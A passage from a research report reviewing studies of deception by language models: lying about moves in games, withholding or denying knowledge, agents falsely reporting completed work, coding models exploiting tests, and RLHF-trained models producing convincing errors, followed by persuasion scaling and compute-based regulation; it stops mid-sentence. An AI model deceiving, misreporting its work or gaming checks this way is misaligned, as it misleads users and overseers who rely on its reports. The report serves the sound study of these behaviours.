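Taylor and Bergen (2026), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, found that reasoning models were more likely to deceive. They tested 18 models in simple two-player games with two possible moves. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if both make the same move, and the other wins if the moves differ. The model chose A or B and sent a message about its choice, and then the other player moved. If the model needs a match and has chosen A, it can win by claiming to have chosen B, because an opponent who believes the claim will choose A to avoid a match.

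The standard prompts never mentioned deception. The researchers ran each condition 144 times and counted how often the message named a different move from the one the model had made. They compared this with two situations in which lying gains nothing. In one, every outcome was worth zero points, and in the other, the opponent moved before the message arrived. The same 11 of the 18 models misstated their moves significantly more often when lying could gain them points than in either situation.

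Two of the 11 models were the thinking version of Qwen3 30B and Magistral Small, which the French company Mistral trained for reasoning. Both misstated their moves in Matching Pennies substantially more often than their ordinary counterparts, Qwen3 30B Instruct and Mistral Small 3.1, and were more selective about when they did it. The ordinary Qwen3 model showed no significant response to any change in incentives.

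The highest rate at which any model misstated its move was about 50%. A good player would lie about this often against a clever opponent, who could reverse the claims of a player who always lied. A model that forgot its own move when writing the message would also reach 50%, but it would do so whether or not lying was to its advantage.

These two pairs come closest of the comparisons here to isolating the effect of reasoning training on deception, but Taylor and Bergen call their evidence correlational because reasoning models usually receive more training overall than their ordinary counterparts. The reasoning versions also write out their reasoning before they play, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the changed weights from the effect of that written reasoning.

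### Why the two results differ

The choice of models cannot fully explain the difference in results, because both studies tested Gemma 3 models. Deliberation made these models more honest in Yuan's dilemmas, but in the other study Gemma 3 12B was one of the models that misstated their moves more often when doing so benefited them.

The task seems to matter more than scale or reasoning training. Taylor and Bergen added "Remember that lying is morally wrong" to the Matching Pennies prompt. Misstatements fell significantly in eight of the 18 models, including Magistral and the thinking version of Qwen3 30B, and GPT-4 Turbo stopped misstating its moves. Yuan's dilemmas already contain a similar cue, since choosing between crediting a colleague and taking the credit is plainly a moral choice, while the original Matching Pennies prompt gives the model only points to pursue.

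An older result also suggests that the task matters. Taylor and Bergen cite a 2024 study by Thilo Hagendorff in which telling models to reason step by step made some of them more deceptive in short stories. As in most of Yuan's experiments, the models reasoned in writing without any extra training, but the effect was the opposite. One plausible explanation for all three results is that reasoning helps a model pursue whatever goal the situation makes prominent. That goal may be doing the right thing in a dilemma and winning in a game.

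The difference in measures could also contribute. Yuan and colleagues measured what a model recommends, while Taylor and Bergen measured what a model did. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might act differently under stress. A model could recommend honesty to a worried employee and still bluff in a game. Asking the same models what message a player *should* send in Matching Pennies could separate the effect of the task from that of the measure.

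The findings on reasoning length conflict less than they seem to. In Taylor and Bergen's games, the four reasoning models whose reasoning they analysed wrote more before misstating a move than before reporting it truthfully. But these models decided how much to write, and planning a bluff may take more words than telling the truth. Yuan and colleagues set the length themselves, so they could measure its effect, and the models they tested became more honest as they deliberated for longer.

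### Are more capable models readier to deceive?

The best evidence on size comes from the Gemma 3 family, whose models share most of their training recipe and differ mainly in size. Taylor and Bergen found no clear pattern in deception as the models got larger. They conclude that the details of training, especially post-training, probably matter more than size.

Models with higher scores on two reasoning tests also tended to increase their lying more when they had an incentive to lie. Four of the six correlations were statistically significant, ranging from 0.53 to 0.59. But these are finished models from many companies, so the correlations cannot separate the effect of reasoning training from that of size or anything else that improves test scores.

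A larger model can score lower on a truthfulness test without being more deceptive, since repeating a mistake is not deception. In earlier research cited by Yuan and colleagues, a model with 6 billion parameters was 17% less truthful than one with 125 million. The test asks about popular misconceptions, and a larger model may repeat more of them because it has learned more of what people commonly say.

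In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in a game with four players and four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and a player in the fourth, the "death room", loses one point. A player alone in a food room earns two points, while two who share a room earn one each. One player knows which room is the death room, and the others do not know that anyone has this information. Eight leading models each took the informed role in 49 games.

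All eight models deceived the other players in at least some games, and on average they did so in 73% of games. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 6% of its games, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in all of them. The definition of deception is broad and includes staying silent. Grok 4.6 mostly withheld what it knew, but the two Claude models usually went further and suggested the death room to another player. Only one of the 392 games fell into the category for false statements about a room's safety or the model's own knowledge.

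The instructions encouraged secrecy by telling every player to maximise its score and telling the informed player that its knowledge was secret. In another version, where all the players knew that one of them had the information, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a few models began to lie outright, and games in the false-statement category rose from one to 42, nearly all because the informed model denied knowing anything when asked.

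Casey and colleagues tested three tiers of model from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, and found that the higher tiers were no less deceptive. Among the Claude models, Sonnet 5 deceived in 59% of its games and the two higher tiers in 100%. Sonnet 5's rate is lower partly because another 24% of its games mixed honest and deceptive behaviour and were counted as neither. OpenAI's models show no steady trend. The top tier, Sol, deceived in 90% of its games and the middle tier, Terra, in 6%, while the overall average implies a rate of about 50% for the lowest tier, Luna.

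### The same models in professional tasks

In *DECEPEVAL* (2026), Xu, Yu and colleagues tested nine models on simulated professional work. For example, an agent might learn from a tool that a file does not exist and then report that it has downloaded it. The researchers wrote 1,532 tasks in two versions, one neutral and one that added a reason or an opportunity to deceive, such as a threatened penalty, a reward, weak checking or conflicting goals. These additions raised the rate of deception for every model in every type of task, by an average of 42 percentage points.

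The relationship between capability and deception depended on the task. When the inducements were present, models with better scores on related benchmarks generally deceived less in tasks that involved using tools and reporting results. They tended to deceive slightly more in coding tasks, where deception included exploiting the tests instead of solving the problem. In long, multi-step tasks, most deception rates were too close to 100% to show a pattern.

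Four models appear in both Casey's and Xu's studies. The table gives the percentage of Four Bridges games in which each model deceived, and its rates in Xu's tasks with the inducements present.

| Model | Four Bridges (%) | Tool use (%) | Coding (%) | Long tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 36.0 | 64.4 | 83.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59 | 36.2 | 68.1 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 | 36.8 | 31.7 | 47.8 |
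| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6 | 45.5 | 27.3 | 84.7 |

Terra was by far the most honest of the four models in the game, but the most deceptive in two of the three types of professional task. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 were 41 points apart in the game but almost identical in tool use. How readily a model deceives in one setting is evidently a poor guide to how readily it deceives in another, so there may be no single tendency to deceive that scale or reasoning training raises or lowers.

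Both studies compare finished products whose sizes and training are mostly secret, so neither can show which stage of training is responsible. Xu's definition of deception also counts statements that conflict with the true state of the environment, even if they match the information the agent had. Some of the deception in long tasks could therefore be honest mistakes by a model that lost track of an update.

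Casey and colleagues isolated the effect of one kind of post-training. They had the open model Qwen3.6-27B play the informed role with its thinking mode off, and it deceived in 86% of games. After fine-tuning that rewarded honest answers over dishonest ones in other situations, the same model deceived in 6% of games, so the honesty carried over to a game it had not practised. This is good evidence that targeted training can change how readily a model deceives. The 86% rate also shows that a model can deceive often without thinking mode, although the game software asked it to write brief private thoughts before each move.

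### Measuring whether anyone is fooled

There is less evidence on skill. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes Hagendorff's finding that some of the larger models of the time, such as GPT-4, could carry out a deceptive strategy, such as misleading a burglar who asks where something is. Taylor and Bergen cite a 2023 experiment by Aidan O'Gara in which more capable models were better deceivers in a game similar to Mafia. These results are consistent with skill growing with scale, but GPT-4's post-training also differed from that of its predecessors.

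Games with hidden roles are a natural way to measure skill at deception, because some players win by fooling the rest. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adapts Among Us into a text game in which a few impostors try to eliminate their crewmates without being caught, and the group votes on whom to eject. Casey and colleagues note that an earlier version of this game already ranks models on both deceiving and detecting deception. Separate scores matter because an impostor can win either by lying well or by facing gullible opponents.

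In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them using Werewolf, a similar game. Each game had two werewolves and six other players. After every statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the listeners recorded whether they thought it was. The werewolves won 70 of 100 games, the villagers won 10, and the other 20 had no declared winner.

Poor detection probably explains much of the werewolves' success. When listeners called a statement deceptive, they were right about 72% of the time. But speakers had labelled 69% of all their statements deceptive, so a listener who called every statement deceptive would have been right almost as often. On average, listeners also suspected the werewolves slightly less than the Seer and the Doctor, who are on the villagers' side.

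The self-reports are a doubtful measure of deception. Villagers, who have little reason to lie, labelled 71% of their statements deceptive, often because they had hedged or left something out. The figures for werewolves also conflict, with deception in 31% of turns according to the paper's summary but in 56 of 74 statements according to its detailed results. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that models' ability to deceive is growing faster than their ability to detect deception, but their experiment cannot test this because it did not compare models of different sizes or with different training.

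The results of Four Bridges show that the victim's fate can be a misleading measure of the deceiver's success too. At least one uninformed player entered the death room in 94% of games, but this still happened in 81% of the games in which the informed player openly named the death room, largely because other players doubted the warning. Most of the victims might have gone there without being deceived.

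People are harder to study this way, but more relevant. Taylor and Bergen cite research in which GPT-4, with the best prompt, convinced people that it was human 54% of the time. To learn whether training improves this skill, researchers would have to have different versions of one model tell people the same lie and compare how many believed each version.

### How training on human approval makes errors convincing

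*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) came close to that design. The researchers tested how well people could spot a model's errors before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the form of preference learning that uses a reward model, so any change comes from the training itself. They did not instruct the models to mislead anyone.

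For one task, the researchers took a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that could answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They trained it with a reward model that predicted human approval. One version of the reward model learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another from general preferences between chatbot replies. For the other task, they trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model. They had too few human ratings, so they imitated a hurried reviewer by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

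The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong output, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of similar arguments | 41.0 | 65.1 |
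| General chatbot preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. When the reward was based on similar arguments, people misjudged 58.5% of the answers after training, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes in both cases, and those who judged the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so they had not become careless.

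After training, when the question-answering model was wrong, it invented more believable evidence, chose quotations selectively and argued more consistently for its answer. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests that reviewers tended to write. In one example, its program passed every test the reviewer tried but only 27% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the reviewer's first test.

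This is evidence of skill at making people believe false things, but not necessarily of deception in the full sense, because the experiment does not establish whether the models had the information to know their answers were wrong. The models were also small and the reviewers had little time, so the effect could be larger or smaller with current models and unhurried experts.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct outputs. These models gave more correct answers, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often than the models trained for approval. This comparison is the most relevant to reasoning RL, which also rewards correct answers. It suggests that rewarding correctness does not in itself make errors more convincing, although these models did not use the long written reasoning that reasoning RL involves.

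Checkable rewards offer only limited protection. In the coding experiment, the model was rewarded for passing two easy tests, and it still learned to write bad programs that looked good. Reasoning RL could have the same effect wherever its tests miss important errors. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported several forms of deception emerging in small Gemma and Qwen models trained as agents, and attributed this to rewards that depend mainly on the final outcome.

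## Do social skills grow with compute as mathematics and coding do?

The evidence so far suggests that social skills don't grow with compute as mathematics and coding do. For several 2025 models, reasoning RL or thinking mode at least doubled scores on competition mathematics but brought no consistent gain in theory of mind. Part of that gap comes from how researchers run and score the tests. Much of the rest probably comes from the reward, since a program can check a mathematical answer at once but cannot check whether someone has changed their mind. Bargaining is an intermediate case because a program can calculate the payoff, and models improve quickly when they practise it.

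### The same models on different subjects

The table combines the mathematics and programming results in *DeepSeek-R1* and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* with the theory-of-mind results of Gong and colleagues. Each figure is the percentage-point change from the ordinary model to the reasoning model, or from thinking off to thinking on.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 to R1 | Qwen3-8B, thinking off to on | Qwen3-32B, thinking off to on |
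|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | +40.6 | +46.9 | +50.4 |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | +7.1 | +10.0 | +8.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +29.7 | +34.7 | +34.4 |
| ToMBench | +3.8 | +5.5 | +2.1 |
| ToMATO | −3.3 | −5.7 | −1.8 |
| Hi-ToM | −14.5 | −7.7 | +9.4 |

The gains on MATH-500 look small because the ordinary models already scored about 90%, so the share of errors eliminated is a fairer measure. R1 made 72% fewer errors than V3 on MATH-500 and 67% fewer on AIME, but only 16% fewer on ToMBench, its best social test. A high starting score therefore can't explain the smaller gain on ToMBench, unless many of the questions R1 still gets wrong have doubtful answer keys.

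The test conditions favoured mathematics, however. Alibaba let its models write up to 38,912 tokens for each AIME problem and DeepSeek allowed R1 32,768, while Gong and colleagues usually allowed 2,048. Alibaba found that its largest model's scores in mathematics, coding and science rose smoothly as it was allowed more thinking tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the thinking models would presumably have gained much less on AIME too.

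These pairs are now old. Liu and colleagues tested a more recent one, GPT-5.4 with reasoning on and off, in their haggling experiment. Reasoning increased the model's bargaining reward, but the increase could be due to chance. The experiment didn't include a mathematics test, so it can't show whether the gap between domains has narrowed.

### Size, thinking and preference training

Alibaba's results for creative writing are a useful comparison because writing, like persuasion, has no answer that a program can check, although this report does not count it as a social skill.

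| Test | 4B, thinking off | 4B, thinking on | 235B, thinking off | 235B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 25.0 | 73.8 | 40.1 | 85.7 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 53.6 | 61.1 | 80.4 | 84.6 |

On AIME, turning on thinking in the 4B model added 49 points, while moving to the 235B model without thinking added 15. On creative writing, the same changes added 7.5 and 27 points. Pretraining does not account for the whole effect of size, because the 4B model learned by imitating larger ones. Still, creative writing resembles persuasion, which clearly improves with scale but has not been shown to benefit from reasoning.

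DeepSeek's intermediate versions of R1 help separate the effects of different rewards. AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard measure how often a judge model prefers a model's replies to those of a reference model. The first stage of reasoning RL raised the AIME mathematics score from 59.0 to 74.0, but AlpacaEval rose only from 50.1 to 55.8 and ArenaHard fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The final stage added rewards based on preferences. AIME then rose only from 78.1 to 79.8, while AlpacaEval rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3.

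Each reward mostly improved what it measured. The final gain on Arena-Hard may be inflated, because DeepSeek used that benchmark's prompt format to create the training data for its reward model. But Qwen3-32B shows a similar pattern. In the two stages after reasoning RL, its Arena-Hard score rose from 86.8 to 93.8, while its AIME score fell from 83.8 to 81.4.

### Rewards that a program can check

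R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, so a program graded about 5.3 million answers. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasive conversations with people took nine minutes on average, so grading 5.3 million conversations of that length would require about 800,000 hours of participants' time. Their reward model learned from roughly a hundredth as many conversations.

Opinion change is also a noisy reward. Suppose people's answers vary by a standard deviation of 20 points for reasons unrelated to the model, and one version of the model is 1 point more persuasive than another. After about 800 conversations with each version (2 × 20² / 1²), the typical random error in the comparison would still be as large as the difference. A program that checks a mathematics answer gives the same result every time.

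Researchers also cannot repeat a conversation with a person from the same starting point. GRPO compares many attempts at the same problem, which works in mathematics because the problem stays the same after each attempt. Hearing one argument, however, changes how a person responds to the next. Researchers would have to give each attempt to a different person, and the differences between people would add to the noise. A reward based on immediate changes of opinion may also measure the wrong thing, because most of such a change can fade within months.

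Replacing people with a reward model solves the problems of cost and repetition, but a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. For this reason, DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks. In R1's final stage, it used preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that more steps with these rewards could lead to such exploitation. *DeepSeek-R1* describes scaling up reinforcement learning without a reliable reward as an open challenge.

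Social skills may therefore grow more slowly because developers have been able to do little reinforcement learning on them. Persuasion might improve much faster with compute if developers had a cheap and accurate way to measure it. Simulated listeners are one attempt at such a measure, though real people may respond differently.

### Checking the reasoning along the way

Gong and colleagues propose a related explanation for how models behave at inference time. In mathematics, a model can check intermediate steps, for instance by substituting a solution back into an equation, so longer reasoning can gather evidence and correct mistakes. They call theory of mind "weakly verifiable" because a story may contain nothing to confirm a model's guess, such as that a character smiled out of embarrassment. Further reasoning may then replace a good first guess with a worse one.

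R1-Zero's training shows that checking is valuable in mathematics. As its accuracy rose, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent in its reasoning. Gong and colleagues tested whether such checking hurts theory of mind by stopping a model's reasoning once it had written "wait" too many times. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs, this raised the Hi-ToM score from 57.1% to 70.1% but made almost no difference on ToMATO and ToMBench.

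The results do not fit the explanation very well. R1 fell furthest behind V3 on Hi-ToM, even though that is the most checkable of the three tests, with most answers following from who was in the room when an object moved. ToMBench includes questions about emotions and intentions, which are harder to check, but the reasoning model did better on it in every pair. Stopping early also prevents unfinished answers, and this could explain much of the gain on Hi-ToM.

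Written reasoning can help without reasoning RL. When Gong and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to reason step by step, its Hi-ToM score rose from 66.5% to 72.3%, close to o3's 74.7%. The same instruction raised Qwen3-32B's score from 52.5% to 64.7% with thinking off.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence that social questions are hard to check. They hid the answer options until the model had finished reasoning, then asked it to choose the one closest to its conclusion. This improved scores on Hi-ToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench. In those two benchmarks, a model asked what one character might invite another to do could reach a sensible answer that was not among the options. Unlike an AIME problem, which has one correct number whatever options are offered, a social question sometimes has a "correct" answer that is only the best of the four listed.

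### Why bargaining trains like mathematics

A program can calculate the result of a price negotiation from the final price and the two sides' limits. When the other side is a language model, researchers can also repeat the same negotiation as often as they like. GRPO can then compare the results of different attempts, and Liu and colleagues' buyer improved a great deal with practice.

So bargaining responds to direct practice much as mathematics does, but getting better at mathematics does not necessarily make a model better at bargaining. Three versions of Qwen3 30B illustrate the difference. Their AIME 2025 scores come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), and their bargaining results come from Liu and colleagues.

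| Version of Qwen3 30B | AIME 2025 (%) | Share of surplus in completed deals (%) | Talks ending in a deal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original release, thinking off | 21.6 | 5.0 | 52.9 |
| Original release, thinking on | 70.9 | 9.5 | 66.8 |
| July 2025 release, no thinking mode | 61.3 | 23.9 | 73.4 |

Turning on thinking and moving to the July release each raised the mathematics score by 40 to 50 points. But thinking raised the model's share of the surplus by less than 5 points, while the July release raised it by 19. The July release was therefore a better bargainer than the original model with thinking on, even though it was weaker at mathematics. Alibaba changed something in its training that improved bargaining in a way the AIME score does not reflect.

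Bargaining is also less like mathematics outside the laboratory. The program needs to know both sides' limits, which real buyers and sellers keep to themselves, and whether an offer is good can depend on the opponent.

### Does one general ability explain all the scores?

Social scores may rise with general ability even if training on mathematics does little for them. Researchers study this with factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed for human test scores. As *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, the language models take the place of the people and the benchmarks take the place of the test items. In the simplest version,

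score = loading × general factor + a part specific to the test.

A test's loading measures how closely its scores follow the general factor. If scores are standardised, the squared loading is the share of the variance in models' scores that the factor explains.

Most such analyses find a very strong general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applied a related method to 19 models and five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and code. It found that one component explained 90% of the variation, compared with the 40% to 60% that the general factor typically explains in human test scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, so the factor explained at least 58% of the variation on each.

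Other analyses find structure beyond a single factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, which found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Comprehension was the factor most closely related to model size, with a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count. Its correlation with reasoning was only 0.51. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) favours a single factor but finds that some tests, such as the mathematics questions in different benchmarks, remain related after accounting for it.

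None of these analyses appears to include a test of persuasion, negotiation or deception, so nobody knows how closely those skills follow the general factor. The six models in the first table of this section allow a very rough check for theory of mind. Their ToMBench scores correlate at 0.95 with their scores on MMLU-Redux, a broad test of knowledge, and at 0.57 with their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Their ToMATO scores correlate at 0.31 with MMLU-Redux and −0.32 with AIME. Six models from three closely related pairs can't establish much, but these results suggest that scores on some social tests follow general knowledge more closely than they follow competition mathematics.

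A strong general factor would make a model's overall ability a useful predictor of its social skill, but it would not show which training input, such as pretraining compute or reasoning reinforcement learning, produced either. Newer models tend to have more of every input, and any of them could create a general factor by raising many scores together.

### Are the scales comparable?

A percentage point of accuracy and a percentage point of opinion change measure different things. A perfect model would score 100% on AIME, but no model could persuade everyone to agree completely, because people have reasons for their views and some will not change them. The persuasion slope of 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute may therefore look small even if persuasive skill is growing quickly.

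Comparing models with people gives a more meaningful scale. On Codeforces, a programming competition site, DeepSeek-V3 did better than 58.7% of human competitors and R1 did better than 96.3%. In the 2026 persuasion contests, AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points. By this standard, models have reached expert level in persuasion as well as coding, even though their persuasive skill appears to grow slowly with compute.

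Some theory-of-mind tests contain shortcuts and others are close to saturation, so a model could score well without much skill, or improve without its score rising. For example, thinking mode made more difference on de Haan and colleagues' modified questions than on the standard ones. The first table probably understates the benefit of reasoning, both for this reason and because of the token limit.

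### Practice that carries over

There is little direct evidence on whether practice in mathematics improves social skills, but researchers have tested the reverse. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a very simple form of poker) and a negotiation game against themselves, learning from wins and losses. They then tested the models on eight benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, without giving them any practice on such problems.

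| Model | Average before (%) | Average after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 |

The researchers attribute the gains to ways of reasoning useful in both domains. They used GPT-4.1 to look for these patterns in the models' written reasoning. Late in training, working through a problem case by case appeared in 72% of game transcripts and 71% of mathematics solutions. Calculating expected values, which is central to poker, appeared in 78% of game transcripts but only 28% of mathematics solutions.

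This is evidence that games can improve mathematics, but not that social practice can. Training the 4B model on Kuhn poker alone raised its average to 43.4, and adding tic-tac-toe and negotiation raised it by only about 1 more point. Kuhn poker involves bluffing, but it also rewards simple probability calculations.

The gains were also much larger for the three base models than for the two models that already had post-training. Self-play may mostly have taught the base models to write out their reasoning and finish with a clear answer, which ordinary post-training also does. After self-play, the 4B model scored 78.2 on MATH-500, while Alibaba's post-trained version scores 84.8 with thinking off and 97.0 with it on.

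The same paper has some evidence of transfer in the other direction, from general post-training to negotiation. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 15.6% of negotiation games, and a version trained through self-play on only that game won 39.1%. An instruction-tuned model without the self-play training won 46.2%. General post-training helped at least as much as practice at the game itself, but the result doesn't show which part of that training helped.

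There was little sign that practising negotiation built a broader social skill. In Truth and Deception, a different game, the negotiation specialist won 82.8% of its games against Gemini, compared with 81.6% for the poker specialist and 79.9% for the tic-tac-toe specialist.

The choice of opponent affected what the models learned. A model that trained only against a fixed version of Gemini went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than those of models trained through self-play. The researchers conclude that it had learned to exploit that opponent. Such exploitation is a problem for training any competitive social skill, even when a program can calculate the reward exactly.

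### New abilities or better use of old ones

Whether reasoning RL should help social skills depends partly on what it teaches a model. New ways of reasoning might be useful in any domain. But if RL mainly makes the model more reliable at solving problems it could already solve, the benefit may be limited to the kinds of problems it was trained on.

Alibaba tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already learned from larger models' answers. Reinforcement learning made the model more reliable, raising its average score from 55.0% to 67.6% on AIME 2024 and from 42.8% to 55.5% on AIME 2025. But it did not increase the number of problems the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts, which stayed at 27 of 30 on AIME 2024 and 25 of 30 on AIME 2025.

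This is only modest evidence for a limit, because the model already solved most of the problems given enough attempts. Alibaba also reports that training the model further to imitate a larger one increased the number of problems solved by one in each year's competition, while reinforcement learning did not increase it.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning does more than this, because rewarding correct answers also encourages correct reasoning. It cites research arguing that prolonged training expands what models can solve. Both sides could be partly right if short training runs mainly make models more reliable and longer ones let them solve new problems.

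DeepSeek gives pretraining much of the credit, because its base model had seen a great deal of mathematics and code and could therefore produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Pretraining data also contains a great deal of argument, negotiation and gossip, so a base model may have social abilities that it does not reliably use. Rewarding correct mathematics would do little to bring them out. That would explain why a one-line instruction to present facts can improve persuasion, while no experiment has yet shown that reasoning RL does.

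### Do larger models learn more efficiently?

Tabacof and Joglekar describe a study by Tan and colleagues of reinforcement learning for mathematics, in which larger Qwen2.5 models consistently learned more than smaller ones from the same amount of compute and data, although the gains showed signs of levelling off. Tabacof and Joglekar know of no comparable study for a task with several participants.

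If social tasks behave like mathematics, larger models should gain more from the same training. In Tabacof and Joglekar's bargaining experiment, larger models gained more at one learning rate, but at a higher rate this pattern largely disappeared among the three larger models. On theory-of-mind tasks, small and large models gained about equally from reinforcement learning with written reasoning.

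Lu and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter models developed reasoning that people could follow and that partly carried over to other tasks. Smaller models often gained a similar amount of accuracy, but their written reasoning did not become clear or structured. Larger models may therefore learn more from social training than multiple-choice scores measure.

The pattern can reverse, with larger models gaining less, when the reward comes from a model's judgement. Tabacof and Joglekar cite research by Hou and colleagues in which larger models benefited less from training on human preferences with a fixed reward model. A plausible reason is that a fixed reward model cannot detect improvements beyond its own ability, and a larger model reaches that limit sooner. Reranking in the persuasion experiments also helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama model more than the 405-billion-parameter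 one. If developers train persuasion with learned rewards, larger models may gain less from that training than from training in mathematics until the reward models improve too.

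## What does this mean for forecasts and risk thresholds?

Training compute is a poor guide to how persuasive the next model will be, because post-training or a better way of choosing replies can add as much persuasiveness as a very large increase in pretraining. A compute threshold will therefore miss some very persuasive systems, but it is still useful for deciding early which models to test.

### What the thresholds trigger

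The European Union, California and New York all attach legal duties to AI models above a certain amount of training compute.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers |
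| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |

Under *Article 51*, a model above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to report that a model has reached or will reach the threshold, and lets the developer argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. Its criteria include the number of users, which matters for persuasion because a model's influence depends on how many people talk with it.

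California imposes its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the same figure for New York.

The EU and California both count more than pretraining when they total a model's training compute. A recital in the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

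This can matter for a model near a threshold. Beam's pretraining compute was about a third of the EU threshold. If its reinforcement learning performed as many operations per chip-hour as its pretraining, the total would be about 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, though the true figure could be above or below it.

California's SB 53 covers catastrophes on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and does not name persuasion as a risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the dangers the law covers: expert help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention, and models that evade control. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems of any size and bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm.

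### How safety frameworks treat persuasion

Developers' safety frameworks mostly set limits based on what a model can do, so they could in principle catch a small model that persuades well. But developers disagree about whether these frameworks should cover persuasion.

In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. It rated GPT-4o medium risk for persuasion and low risk in the other three. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from the tracked categories. Under the revised framework, a tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

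OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It planned to handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Such restrictions depend on the company noticing misuse, because the models rarely refuse to persuade people. In the August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI complied with the persuasion task in every conversation.

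Google DeepMind took the opposite course in September 2025 and added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It said the addition put into practice its research on how generative AI can manipulate people. The threshold applies to models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm.

The two companies seem to disagree mainly about how severe the harm could be. Opinion changes from a single conversation mostly fade, so they fit poorly with OpenAI's focus on sudden or irreversible harm. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns high-stakes situations, where one bad decision can do lasting damage even if the person later changes their mind.

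The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to Google DeepMind's position. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI signed the Code, so it has to assess manipulation for its largest models in Europe even though it removed persuasion from its own framework. This duty applies only to models with systemic risk, usually those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

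### A worked forecast

Suppose that in August 2024 someone had tried to forecast when OpenAI would have a model as persuasive as the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, using only the trend in pretraining compute. The trend is 1.59 points per tenfold increase, and the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o was 3.50 points. The forecast would therefore require

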